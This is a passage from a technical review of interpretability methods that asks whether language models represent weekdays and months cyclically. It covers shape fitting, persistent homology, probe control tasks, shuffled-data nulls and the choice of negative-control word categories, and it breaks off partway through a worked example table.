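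Tiblias and colleagues applied it to three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using short stories about three people and a question. When the stories gave dates and the question was who had done something first, the circle fitted best in all three models. The semicircle came second in two and third in the other. When the question was who had been born in a certain season, unordered clusters fitted best in all three, although the stories contained the same kind of dates. So a model doesn't have one fixed shape for dates, and researchers who report a circle should say which prompts produced it. For events of the twentieth century, such as a pope's election, a semicircle fitted best in one of the models, as expected for an open order.

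The team warns that different shapes often have similar stress scores. It therefore repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times and preferred a shape only if it was significantly better than every other. The preferred shape is still only the best of those tested. A strip with decaying inner products, for example, matches neither the semicircle nor the line exactly.

Small closed categories pose a more serious problem, because seven affinely independent centroids can be mapped linearly onto a circle, a semicircle or a line without error. If the held-out activations come from new sentences with the same seven weekdays, all three shapes will have low stress whatever the real geometry is. Clusters would be at a disadvantage in three dimensions, which have room for only four equidistant points. That is enough for the four seasons, but seven weekdays would need six dimensions. In three dimensions,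 a perfect simplex of weekdays would therefore fit the circle better than the clusters, even though clusters are the correct answer.

The paper's experiments mostly avoid this problem. Their dates cover the whole year rather than a handful of members, and using more dimensions gave similar results. But none of the datasets was about weekdays. Anyone who applies the method to weekdays should use at least six dimensions and hold out whole weekdays rather than individual sentences.

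### Why persistent homology is weak here

Persistent homology detects holes in a set of points, so it can be used to look for a ring. It joins every pair of points closer than some threshold, fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined, and raises the threshold step by step. A loop appears when the points first link up into a ring and disappears when the triangles fill it. Loops that last over a wide range of thresholds count as real.

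In principle, this separates all three cases. In a regular simplex, every pair joins at the same distance, so no loop appears. In the made-up strip, the ends meet only after all the other members have joined. In the made-up ring, a loop appears at a distance of 0.75 and lasts until 1.12.

With so few members, however, the result depends on a handful of distances. In a perfect heptagon of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 0.87 and disappears at 1.95, about 2.2 times as far. The factor is 3.3 for twelve points and would be far larger for hundreds of points along a circle, which is where the method is powerful. If only the distance between Sunday and Monday in the made-up ring increases by half, the main loop appears at 0.99 instead of 0.75 and loses nearly two thirds of its lifetime. A second loop appears around the missing link between Sunday and Monday and lasts exactly as long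 as the first. One unusual pair of days is enough to make the result ambiguous, and real categories have such pairs, such as those involving "May" among the months.

The method also ignores labels, so the researcher must still check that the members follow calendar order around the loop. Collecting more sentences about each day adds little, because the activations cluster around the seven days with gaps between them. A thousand more sentences about Tuesday would make its centroid more precise, but the ring would still have only seven points.

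## What do random labels and shuffled data control for?

A first-harmonic share or a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. The easiest comparison is a null, in which the researcher randomises part of the data and repeats the analysis. Randomising usually removes several properties at once, so a result that beats a null may be due to any of them.

### A random tag for every word

The best-known null for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe with enough labelled examples could learn a task by itself, using nothing from the activations except which word it was looking at. Their control task measures how well a probe can do this. For part-of-speech tagging, it gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. "Dog" might always be a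 verb. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word, and it can only guess at words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the true task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They trained probes on nearly 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model.

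| Probe | True tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes tag equally well, but the large one can also memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers, because a linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

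Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this using a model with random weights, on which control-task accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity can also be negative, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports throughout training for two measures of how words depend on each other grammatically. Those measures depend on the rest of the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word itself, which the probe could read easily.

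### Information and effort instead of accuracy

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why a probe should lose marks for memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation. They propose measuring how much an activation $R$ reveals about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once we know the activation. A probe's average loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the best probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. As a baseline, they replace each activation with a vector $c(R)$ that depends on the word alone, and compute the gain from context:

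$$G=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R).$$

BERT's activations predicted part-of-speech tags better than simple word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. In English, the gain was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty about the tags.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out a problem with their own measure. In principle, a model's activations determine the sentence that produced them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of the model. Models differ in how easy this information is to extract.

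Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that ease in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends a first batch of labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

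$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after batch $i$. A probe that learns quickly makes the message short. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% on true tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the true tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. On the layer below, accuracy was actually higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet they still took more bits (302 against 173).

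Researchers still use the original control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. The survey describes the control as random labels for "inputs", without specifying whether each word or each example gets a label. The difference matters because a probe trained on labels shuffled across examples learns nothing it can apply to new examples, so almost any working probe will beat that control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples. Across 13 models, accuracy on a three-way task fell to 33%, which is chance, compared with 69–91% for the real labels.

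### Seven words and seven labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag, is nearly uninformative for weekdays. A real tag such as "noun" covers thousands of words, so a probe can learn something they share, but with random tags it has to learn each word separately. Each weekday class contains only one word, so a probe has to learn the true labels word by word too.

A linear probe, with its weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$ for each day $k$, shows this exactly. Let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the seven labels, so that Monday might become "Thursday". Define a new probe by

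$$w'_{\pi(k)}=w_k,\qquad b'_{\pi(k)}=b_k.$$

The new probe gives label $\pi(k)$ the score that the old probe gave day $k$. Its accuracy, loss and weight sizes are unchanged. Selectivity is therefore zero, apart from random variation in training, whether the days lie on a ring, a line or a simplex.

The alternative measures don't distinguish the true labels from reshuffled ones. The probe learns both equally quickly, so the description length is the same. If the days are equally common, the mutual information is at most $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits, and a model that separates the days perfectly reaches this maximum for all 5,040 labellings. The gain from context is zero because the word alone determines the label.

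Drawing each word's label independently, as Hewitt and Liang did, makes the control even easier, because some days usually share a label and the probe has fewer groups to tell apart. Seven random draws from seven labels produce 4.6 different labels on average, and all seven only 0.6% of the time.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar failure for about eight colour words. The control probe matched or beat the real one in all six models. In a Llama model, for example, the control scored 88% and the real probe 82%. An answer counted as correct if it was among the probe's top ten guesses, so a probe could score well by always ranking the colour words first, whatever the activation. The paper rightly does not count these results as evidence.

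Suppose a probe identifies the weekday 99% of the time. If the labels of individual prompts are shuffled, a probe can only guess among the seven days, which is right 14% of the time, so the original probe beats this control by 85 points. But the same probe has zero selectivity against a control that gives each day one fixed random label. Together, these results show only that the seven names have different activations.

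### Choosing what to randomise

Other nulls remove different properties, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | What it shows if the weekdays beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random label for each prompt | Activations and label frequencies | Any link between words and labels | The names differ |
| Shuffled order of the days | All distances between centroids | Which day is where | The calendar order is not arbitrary |
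| Category labels shuffled within matched bins | Frequency, length and capitals | Membership of the category | The weekdays share something besides these properties |
| Randomly drawn matched words | Frequency, length and capitals | Relations among the words | The weekdays are more related than random words |
| Surface features without activations | Frequency, length and capitals | Everything else in the activations | The activations add something to these features |
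| An untrained model | Prompts, tokens and architecture | Everything learned from text | The pattern comes from training |

For seven days, the tour test already compares all 360 cyclic orders, so they don't need to be sampled at random. The first-harmonic share is a worse choice for an order shuffle. If the days lie evenly along a straight line, calendar order has a share of 66%, but Monday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday has 99%. That order runs along the line to Sunday and then back, so position along the line nearly follows a single wave. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had the days in the wrong order.

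Shuffling labels within bins preserves their relationship to any nuisance property that all items in a bin share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that classify states in a chain of reasoning as "recovering" or "failed". Later positions might have a different success rate, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For weekdays, bins can be so narrow that they contain no other words, in which case shuffling the category label within them changes nothing.

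An untrained model is a good null for tests of calendar order but a poor one for tests of separation, because random starting vectors already differ from word to word and a random network preserves much of its input. Before any training of the open model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell with 93% accuracy which of two people in a short story would receive an object. A calendar-order ring in an untrained model, however, would have to come from chance, the prompts, the tokens or the analysis.

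An untrained control model must also have untrained word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network ran on ELMo's trained word vectors, and Voita and Titov also kept the trained embedding layer in their random model. Simple word embeddings already place the months in a circle, so such a model could show a month ring even though its upper layers had learned nothing.

### Matched controls in Pythia-160M

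He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the 93% result in *Learning to Read Out*. They also combined several of these nulls in a study of when the unembeddings of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, come to reflect 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a probe on two thirds of the vocabulary to separate the category's words from all others, then tested it on the rest. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on words inside and outside the category. The median score across categories rose from 0.50 before the model's training to 0.87 at the end.

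One control used only properties of the tokens, including frequency, length, letter case, a leading space and the size of the unembedding vector. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the median score of the real probes was higher. The other two controls drew random tokens matched on these properties, or shuffled the category labels within matched bins. Both used 20 randomisations per category. If $b$ of $N$ randomised scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

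$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+N}.$$

With $N=20$ randomisations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21\approx0.048$, so a category reaches the 5% level only if it beats every randomised score. A Bonferroni correction for 35 categories would require $p\le0.05/35$, and therefore at least 699 randomisations. Having only 20 matters less for the overall result, because 33 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both nulls by step 512, and all 35 did by step 1000. By chance, about two would exceed that percentile for a given null.

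These nulls did not control for variants of the same word. For example, "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, and 37% of the category tokens in the test set had a variant in the training set. Randomising separated these variants as well as the categories, so the real probes had an advantage unrelated to meaning. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.84. The score for nouns for relations, which had 24 tokens from 14 words, fell to 0.50 at every checkpoint. The team did not repeat the nulls with this split. Because "Monday" and "MONDAY" can also be different tokens, testing a probe for weekdays as a category on a new day requires holding out every form of that day's name.

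Even matched random words may be too weak a control, because they have no structure of their own. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) used a control with real but irrelevant structure. Across 32 models, they tested whether a probe's success at recovering sentence structure predicts how well the model recognises grammatical sentences. Their control probe recovered distances between simple word vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. Its score also correlated strongly with performance on one grammar test, on irregular word forms, so they distrusted the few significant correlations they had found for the syntax probes.

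### Shuffling a conversation

Shuffling sequential data also removes their smoothness. This matters in an informal experiment that tested whether a small Llama model represents the turns of a conversation as a cycle, from user to assistant and back. Each token received a phase $\varphi$, which rose from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 over the assistant's.

One linear probe predicted $\varphi$ about as well as another predicted $\sin2\pi\varphi$ and $\cos2\pi\varphi$. The author also searched for pairs of principal components that completed one wave per round, and the best pair showed a noisy wheel. After the author shuffled the activations among the tokens, neither probe beat the baseline, and a repeated search for the best pair found no wheel. The author concluded that the most likely shape was a helix, which combines a line with a circle.

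Repeating the search on shuffled data was good practice, because trying many planes can produce a wheel by chance. But shuffling also removes the gradual changes in some parts of the activations, which arise because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose the model tracks only progress through the round, along an open, bent path with coordinates $\varphi-\tfrac12$ and $(\varphi-\tfrac12)^2$. If the phases are evenly spread, the first coordinate accounts for $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance of the sine, and the second accounts for $90/\pi^4$, or 92%, of the variance of the cosine. The sine and cosine probe would score 77% on average on the original data and about zero on the shuffled data, even though the path never closes. The shuffle therefore cannot rule out phantom oscillations, which are waves that smooth data produce without any cycle. Shuffling historical years would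 have the same weakness.

A better null exchanges whole sequences of labels between examples, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does. For conversations, this would mean pairing the activations from one conversation with the phases from another. Both would still change smoothly, but the phases would no longer match the turns, because turns vary in length. He et al. use a related method for measures of change during training. They shift each measure in time by a random amount, which keeps its shape but breaks its alignment with the others.

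If the real phases outperform such a null, the model probably tracks the turns rather than merely drifting as the conversation goes on. The activations could still follow an open path that restarts each round instead of a circle. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to measure whether the activations at the end of the assistant's turn lie close to those at the start of the user's next turn.

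## Which categories make good negative controls?

Shuffles and random labels alter the data for the months, whereas a negative-control category keeps the analysis the same and replaces the months with other words. The idea comes from epidemiology. Suppose pensioners who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who don't. If the vaccinated pensioners were healthier to begin with, they should also break fewer bones, even though the vaccine doesn't prevent fractures. A researcher who finds fewer fractures among them has found a bias, and should suspect that it affects the deaths too.

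*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) takes the idea of negative controls from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2010 definition as two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the effect under study, and it must share the biases of the real test.

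A good negative control for the months is a word category that lacks the claimed cyclic structure but is subject to the same influences that could produce a false ring. These include the small number of words, their shared place in sentences, and the researcher's choice of layer and plane. A category that works well against one suspected bias can be useless against another.

A bad control can mislead in either direction, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn about medical research in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*. If the control category also forms a ring, it will discredit a real finding. If the bias that affects the months doesn't affect the control, the lack of a ring in the control doesn't rule out that bias. Researchers rarely justify their choice on either point. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% did not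 specify the type of bias they were trying to address and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

### Kinds of category and the claims they test

Two questions sort most closed categories: does the order close, and is it about time? Unordered and randomly assembled sets complete the table.

| Kind | Examples | What it tests in a study of weekdays or months |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic and temporal | Weekdays, months, clock hours | Whether the method finds a ring where it should |
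| Cyclic, not temporal | Compass points, hues, the circle of fifths | Whether the ring is about time |
| Open and temporal | Historical years, life stages | Whether the order closes, when both sets are about time |
| Open, not temporal | School grades, military ranks | Whether the order closes, when only the test category is about time |
| Unordered | Card suits, blood types, continents | Whether the members have any order |
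| Randomly assembled | Apple, river, chair, cloud, tiger, bridge | What the method finds in words that form no category |

The first row is a positive control. Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls for biases that hide an effect, because negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting them. Noise is one such bias, since it makes the distances between centroids more alike. If a method can't find a ring among the months, its failure to find one among the card suits is only weak evidence that the suits have no ring.

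Some of the non-temporal orders in the table are still linked to time. Pupils move up one school grade a year, and officers rise through the ranks during a career. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc to diamond in ten steps, has no link with time, but its words are rarer than those for grades and ranks.

Four-member sets can form a ring even when they have no cyclic order. Blood types, for example, depend on two antigens, A and B. Type O has neither, type AB has both, and the other two types have one each. If a model represented only these two facts, with equal weight, the types would form a perfect square in the order O, A, AB, B, with a first-harmonic share of 100%. This ring would be a real feature of the representation. The same can happen with any four words that differ in two yes-or-no properties, including the card suits, which have two colours and two kinds of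 shape.

Randomly assembled sets can be more or less random. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) examines whether the embeddings of word pairs with the same relation, such as singular and plural, differ by the same vector. One of its baselines uses entirely random words. Another pairs mismatched categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, so that each half still comes from a coherent group. An equivalent control for months would draw some sets from a single group, such as city names, and others from the whole vocabulary. If rings appeared only in the city sets, the cause would have to be something that cities share.

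### What to match

A control is open to the same biases as the months only if its words resemble theirs in the properties that cause those biases.

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Number of members | Count them, and cut down the larger set |
| Tokens per word | Run the model's tokenizer on each word with a space in front |
| Frequency | Count each word in a large sample of text, and look for counts within a factor of two |
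| Capitals | Find the share of mid-sentence uses with a capital letter |
| Part of speech | Tag a sample of sentences |
| Prompt fit | Average the log-probability that the model gives the word after each prompt |
| Recitation as a list | For each member, find how often the same other member comes next |
| Double meanings | Read 100 random uses of each word and count those with the intended sense |
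| Shared spelling | Compare the beginnings and endings of the words |

A comparison should use the same number of members from each category, because that number sets the first-harmonic share expected without any order. The share is 67% for four suits but only 18% for twelve months, so comparing all the suits with all the months could favour the suits even if the months were cyclic. To match a smaller control, a test can use every third month, which gives four evenly spaced months, or every second, which gives six. Seven is prime, so weekdays cannot be reduced this way and need controls with seven members, such as the deadly sins.

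Differences in tokens can create geometric effects that look like effects of meaning. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied why representations of numbers spread apart where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10. One of its controls replaced the numbers with nonsense tokens whose order came only from the prompt. These tokens still showed a small effect, but the effect was about ten times as large with real numbers, whose digits and tokens change at the boundary.

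Prompt fit depends on more than grammar, because some prompts push the model harder to choose among a category's members. In calendar sums such as "What day is two days after Monday?", Gupta and colleagues found that the seven weekday names together had 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position. In their ordinary sentences, the figure was 2% at the position where they read the activations. Comparing weekdays in sums with suits in ordinary sentences would therefore be unfair.

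The prompt must also not supply an order, because that can make a control set unusable. David and Fomin gave Gemma-31B a numbered list of their unordered nouns. When the prompt stated only the list, the distance between the last noun and the first was 2.7 times the typical distance between neighbours. When the prompt added that the last item led back to the first, the ratio fell to 1.06 and the nouns formed a ring.

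Researchers can check how often a set appears as a fixed list in training text by counting which member comes next, within about ten words, after each mention of a given member. In a six-member set with no fixed list, each of the other five should come next about 20% of the time. If most members have one dominant successor, the set has an order in text, even if it has none in the world. For example, when writers always list the continents alphabetically, Antarctica comes right after Africa, regardless of geography.

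Spelling is easy to overlook. *The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams* found January much closer to February than February was to March at one layer, and asked whether the shared ending "-uary" or the other meaning of "march" was responsible. The four months that end in "-ber" are a bigger worry, because they are consecutive. Suppose a model recorded only whether a month has this ending. The first-harmonic share for the calendar would be

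$$F=\frac{\frac{2}{12}\left(\dfrac{\sin 60^\circ}{\sin 15^\circ}\right)^2}{4-\frac{16}{12}}\approx\frac{1.87}{2.67}\approx70\%,$$

although the model would know nothing about the calendar. The numerator adds four consecutive points on the circle as vectors, and the denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no property that four of the twelve months have. A control for this could use twelve city names in a made-up cycle, with four names ending in "-ton" next to each other.

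Some properties that are hard to match across categories can easily be varied within one. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, searched for a small set of directions that support logical inference. The model had to answer 1 or 2, so directions that only handled these labels could have been mistaken for logical ones. They used the same labels in most of the control tasks, and asked one set of general-knowledge questions twice, first with the labels 1 and 2 and then with A and B. The unaltered models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two versions, so a larger difference after an intervention would have suggested that the intervention affected how the model handled the labels. Similarly, a researcher who can't find a capitalized control category could test the months in lower case, or in French, which doesn't capitalize them.

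### Hidden structure in the candidates

Several obvious candidates have more structure than they seem to. The planets, for example, have an order by distance from the Sun. They are also linked to the days of the week. Ancient astronomers counted seven planets, including the Sun and Moon, and the Romans named the days after them. French still has *mardi* for Mars, *mercredi* for Mercury, *jeudi* for Jupiter and *vendredi* for Venus. A model that has read about the history of the calendar could place the planets in weekday order, which makes them a particularly poor control for weekdays.

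Zodiac signs match the months in number and have capital letters, but they are a poor negative control because they divide the same year, which makes them both temporal and cyclic. In antiquity they even served as months. *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025), a paper on an ancient Greek astronomical device, describes the calendar of Dionysios, which had eleven zodiac months of 30 days and a twelfth of 35 or 36.

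Colours form a hue circle, so they can test whether a ring is specific to time but not whether a ring requires a cyclic category. Bridge players rank the suits from clubs through diamonds and hearts to spades, which is also alphabetical order in English. Continents have a rough cycle too, since a traveller going east from the Americas reaches Europe and Africa, then Asia, and returns across the Pacific. This cycle could confound a test because linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from model activations, as Karkada and colleagues point out.

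Letters of the alphabet also have a layout, on the keyboard, although they seem safer as controls. David and Fomin tested nine letters that form a three-by-three block on a keyboard. In Qwen-27B, the distances between the letters' representations correlated at 0.53 with their distances on the keyboard and at 0.31 with their distances in alphabetical order. The keyboard pattern was weak in Gemma-31B.

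A category can also make a poor control if the way its members are used in text doesn't match their structure in the world. The four compass points form a cycle that has nothing to do with time. *The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams* found that at some layers of a Qwen3 model, north was more similar to south than to east, even though north and south are opposite each other on a compass. The author suspects that phrases such as "north-south divide" are the cause. If the compass points failed to form a ring at those layers, that would not show that only cycles of time form rings.

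Researchers can find many of these problems from co-occurrence counts before running the model. Suppose they consider six colour words as an unordered control and list them alphabetically. The entries below are made up and use the scale of the normalised co-occurrence matrix, where 0 is chance.

| | blue | green | orange | purple | red | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
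| green | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| orange | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| purple | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| red | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| yellow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

The table has no obvious pattern. After subtracting the row and column means, its eigenvalues are 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They don't depend on the order in which the words are listed, so the researcher doesn't need to guess one. If every pair of words had the average entry, 0.36, all five eigenvalues would be 0.64, and the two largest would hold 40% of the variance instead of 63%. Plotting the words by their two leading coordinates puts red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in that order around a hexagon. The plot is necessary because three clusters of two words each would also make the two largest eigenvalues equal.

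Real tables contain counting errors. Let $r$ be the number of times two words appear together, divided by the number that chance predicts. The entry is $M=2(r-1)/(r+1)$. If the pair appears together $N$ times, the relative error of $r$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, so the error of the entry is about

$$\frac{dM}{dr}\cdot\frac{r}{\sqrt N}=\frac{4r}{(r+1)^2}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt N}\le\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

With 100 joint appearances, the error is up to 0.1, or half the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 in the colour table. The error is larger in practice because mentions of a pair of words cluster in the same documents. Rare words can therefore seem unordered only because their counts are too small to show an order. A useful check is to split the text in half and see whether both halves give the same leading order.

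The table can rule out a candidate, but passing isn't enough to show that the candidate is a good control. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry between two months, the months still formed a circle because seasonal words supplied the order. A candidate that passes should therefore also be checked in word embeddings for the whole vocabulary.

### What published studies have compared

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the tests used for weekday rings to card suits, blood types or continents. Golechha and colleagues used nonsense categories as a similar control, but they tested whether categories form simplices, not rings.

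David and Fomin come closest to comparing different kinds of category. They calculated the rank correlation between the distance separating two members and the number of steps between them around a stated cycle. Without any instruction about order, the correlation was about 0.6 to 0.8 for weekdays, months and clock hours, about 0.3 for zodiac signs, and negative for musical notes. They did not report it for their arbitrary nouns, which would have been the unordered control.

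A linear scale of pitch, which is how David and Fomin describe the notes, can't explain a negative score. Seven members evenly spaced on a straight line score about 0.6 on this test, wherever the line begins. The earlier strip with two ends, whose inner products decay as $e^{-d/3}$, scores 0.82. So the notes were probably not in the stated order at all, perhaps because their names have so many other uses. An open order could also produce scores like those of the weekdays, and the comparison lacks an open category that the model clearly has in order, such as military ranks.

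*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* did include an open order, the number words from "one" to "ten", alongside weekdays and months. It fitted a probe made of sine waves to all but one member of each set, then tested it on the one left out. In all six models, the probe identified 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months. It also identified up to 8 of the 10 number words. The paper concludes that circular representations extend to other ordered data, but a sine wave that completes only part of a cycle can also describe an open order. The errors for days and months always fell on the first item in the list, even when the team reversed the list, so they came from the probe rather than from Monday or January. An unordered set would have shown how often such a probe succeeds when there is no order to find.

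### Choosing controls for the months

If a researcher claims that a model represents the months as a closed cycle, the evidence might instead reflect biases common to any small set of names, as well as the months' spelling, double meanings and recitation in a fixed order. The ideal control would be a category of twelve common, capitalised, single-token words that have no cyclic order and fit in the same sentences as the months.

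No familiar set of twelve makes a good negative control. Many divide time, including the zodiac signs, the hours on a clock face and the animals of the Chinese zodiac. The number words from "one" to "twelve" form a linear sequence, but they also name the hours. The twelve grades of American schools have ordinal names, such as "first" and "second", which also appear in dates. The twelve apostles have no widely used order, but two are called James and most of the names are common first names.

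Using fewer months is easier than adding members to the control categories. February, April, June, August, October and December are evenly spaced around the year, leave out both March and May, and are enough for the tour test. However, April, June and August are also first names, and October and December still share an ending.

Several six-member sets can now serve as controls, each with known flaws.

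| Control | Kind | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish | Unordered | Lists are often alphabetical, some of the languages are related, and the words are also adjectives |
| Sergeant, Lieutenant, Captain, Major, Colonel, General | Open, not temporal | "Major" and "general" have other meanings, and the words need different sentences |
| Cambrian, Ordovician, Silurian, Devonian, Carboniferous, Permian | Open and temporal | The words are rare and may need several tokens |
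| Red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple | Cyclic, not temporal | The words have no capitals and are also adjectives |
| Six place names drawn at random | Randomly assembled | Places have positions on a map |

The first set, the official languages of the United Nations, is the best match for the months because both fit the same sentence, as in "She wrote it in April" and "She wrote it in French". Colours and place names fit that sentence too. The ranks don't, so comparing them with the months requires a second template that suits both, such as "The next word on the list was".

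The next step is to measure the properties from the matching list and compute the co-occurrence table for each set. English, French and Spanish may form a cluster in the language set. That would be tolerable, because a cluster isn't a cycle, but the researcher should know about it before looking at activations. If a set's table shows a clear ring, the researcher has to drop that set.

An unordered control also needs a stated order, because the first-harmonic share depends on the order. The fairest choice is the order in which people recite the set, which is calendar order for the months and alphabetical order for the languages. If the researcher instead searches all 60 orders for the one that makes the languages look most circular, they must apply the same search to the months.

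Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide what counts as a null result before the analysis. Here that means fixing the layers, templates and measures, and the score above which a control counts as having a ring.

### Why one control is not enough

A single control proves little statistically, because the months would score higher half the time even if the two categories did not differ. As with randomised scores, reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 interchangeable controls, and the months must score higher than all of them. Researchers will not find 19 natural categories that match the months, but they can build the controls from random place names. Nineteen separate sets of six need 114 names, while sets of twelve need 228, which is another reason to use only six months.

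Medical researchers have used this many controls. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the spread of bias from many negative controls. Its inventors used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. The method assumes that the controls together reflect the bias in the real test. Random place names would not reflect every such bias, since people don't recite them in a fixed order or treat them as a complete set.

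The natural categories cover those gaps, and they are more useful together because they have different flaws. If only the languages failed to form a ring, a critic could object that languages are less often listed in a fixed order. Including the ranks addresses that objection, because people do list them in order. One weakness of the ranks is their double meanings, which the geological periods largely lack.

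Bots and colleagues are more cautious and consider it unclear whether extra controls help to detect bias. The results may conflict, and averaging them can hide bias that individual controls show. One option they mention is to rank the controls beforehand by how well each meets the two conditions. For the months, the languages would come first among the unordered sets and the ranks first among the open ones, with the geological periods last because their words are rare.

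## How should results on control categories be read?

A control category can reveal a bias only if researchers analyse it in the same way as the weekdays. If they pick the layer where the weekdays form the clearest ring and then measure the names of seven languages at that layer, the weekdays will tend to score higher even if the model represents neither category as a cycle.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. The paper recommends choosing with one part of the data and testing with another. An accidental ring of weekdays would reappear on new prompts, though, so it is safer to choose the layer using another category. For example, a researcher could find the layer where the months form the clearest ring and use it for the weekdays and all their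 controls.

Researchers who ran a search on the weekdays need to run the same search on every control and compare the best scores. He et al. faced a similar problem when they read the same activations with unembeddings from many stages of training. They picked the best unembedding after scoring, so they treated its accuracy as an upper bound.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

Before looking at any results, researchers should write down:

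1. the statistic, such as the first-harmonic share, and the stated order of each category
2. the layer and the token position
3. the templates and the number of prompts per member, which should be the same for every category
4. the difference between categories that would count as a positive result.

The token position matters because a model's activations at each token also reflect the tokens before it. Gupta and colleagues usually read activations at the weekday itself, but in their tests of uncertainty between two days they read them at the full stop, after both days had appeared.

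The number of prompts matters because noise hides a ring. If the errors in the centroids are unrelated and equally large, and they make up a fraction $e$ of the measured variance, the expected share is roughly

$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)F+e\,\frac{2}{n-1}.$$

A true share of 62% for seven members would fall to 48% if half the variance were noise. A control with fewer prompts than the weekdays could therefore look less circular because of noise alone.

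### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. The unordered control is Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, in alphabetical order. The open control is the military ranks from corporal to general. All three categories have seven members, so $2/(n-1)$ is one third.

| Category | First-harmonic share | Share divided by 1/3 | Orders scoring at least as high | Exact p-value |
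|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 62% | 1.86 | 1 of 360 | 0.003 |
| Languages | 37% | 1.11 | 118 of 360 | 0.33 |
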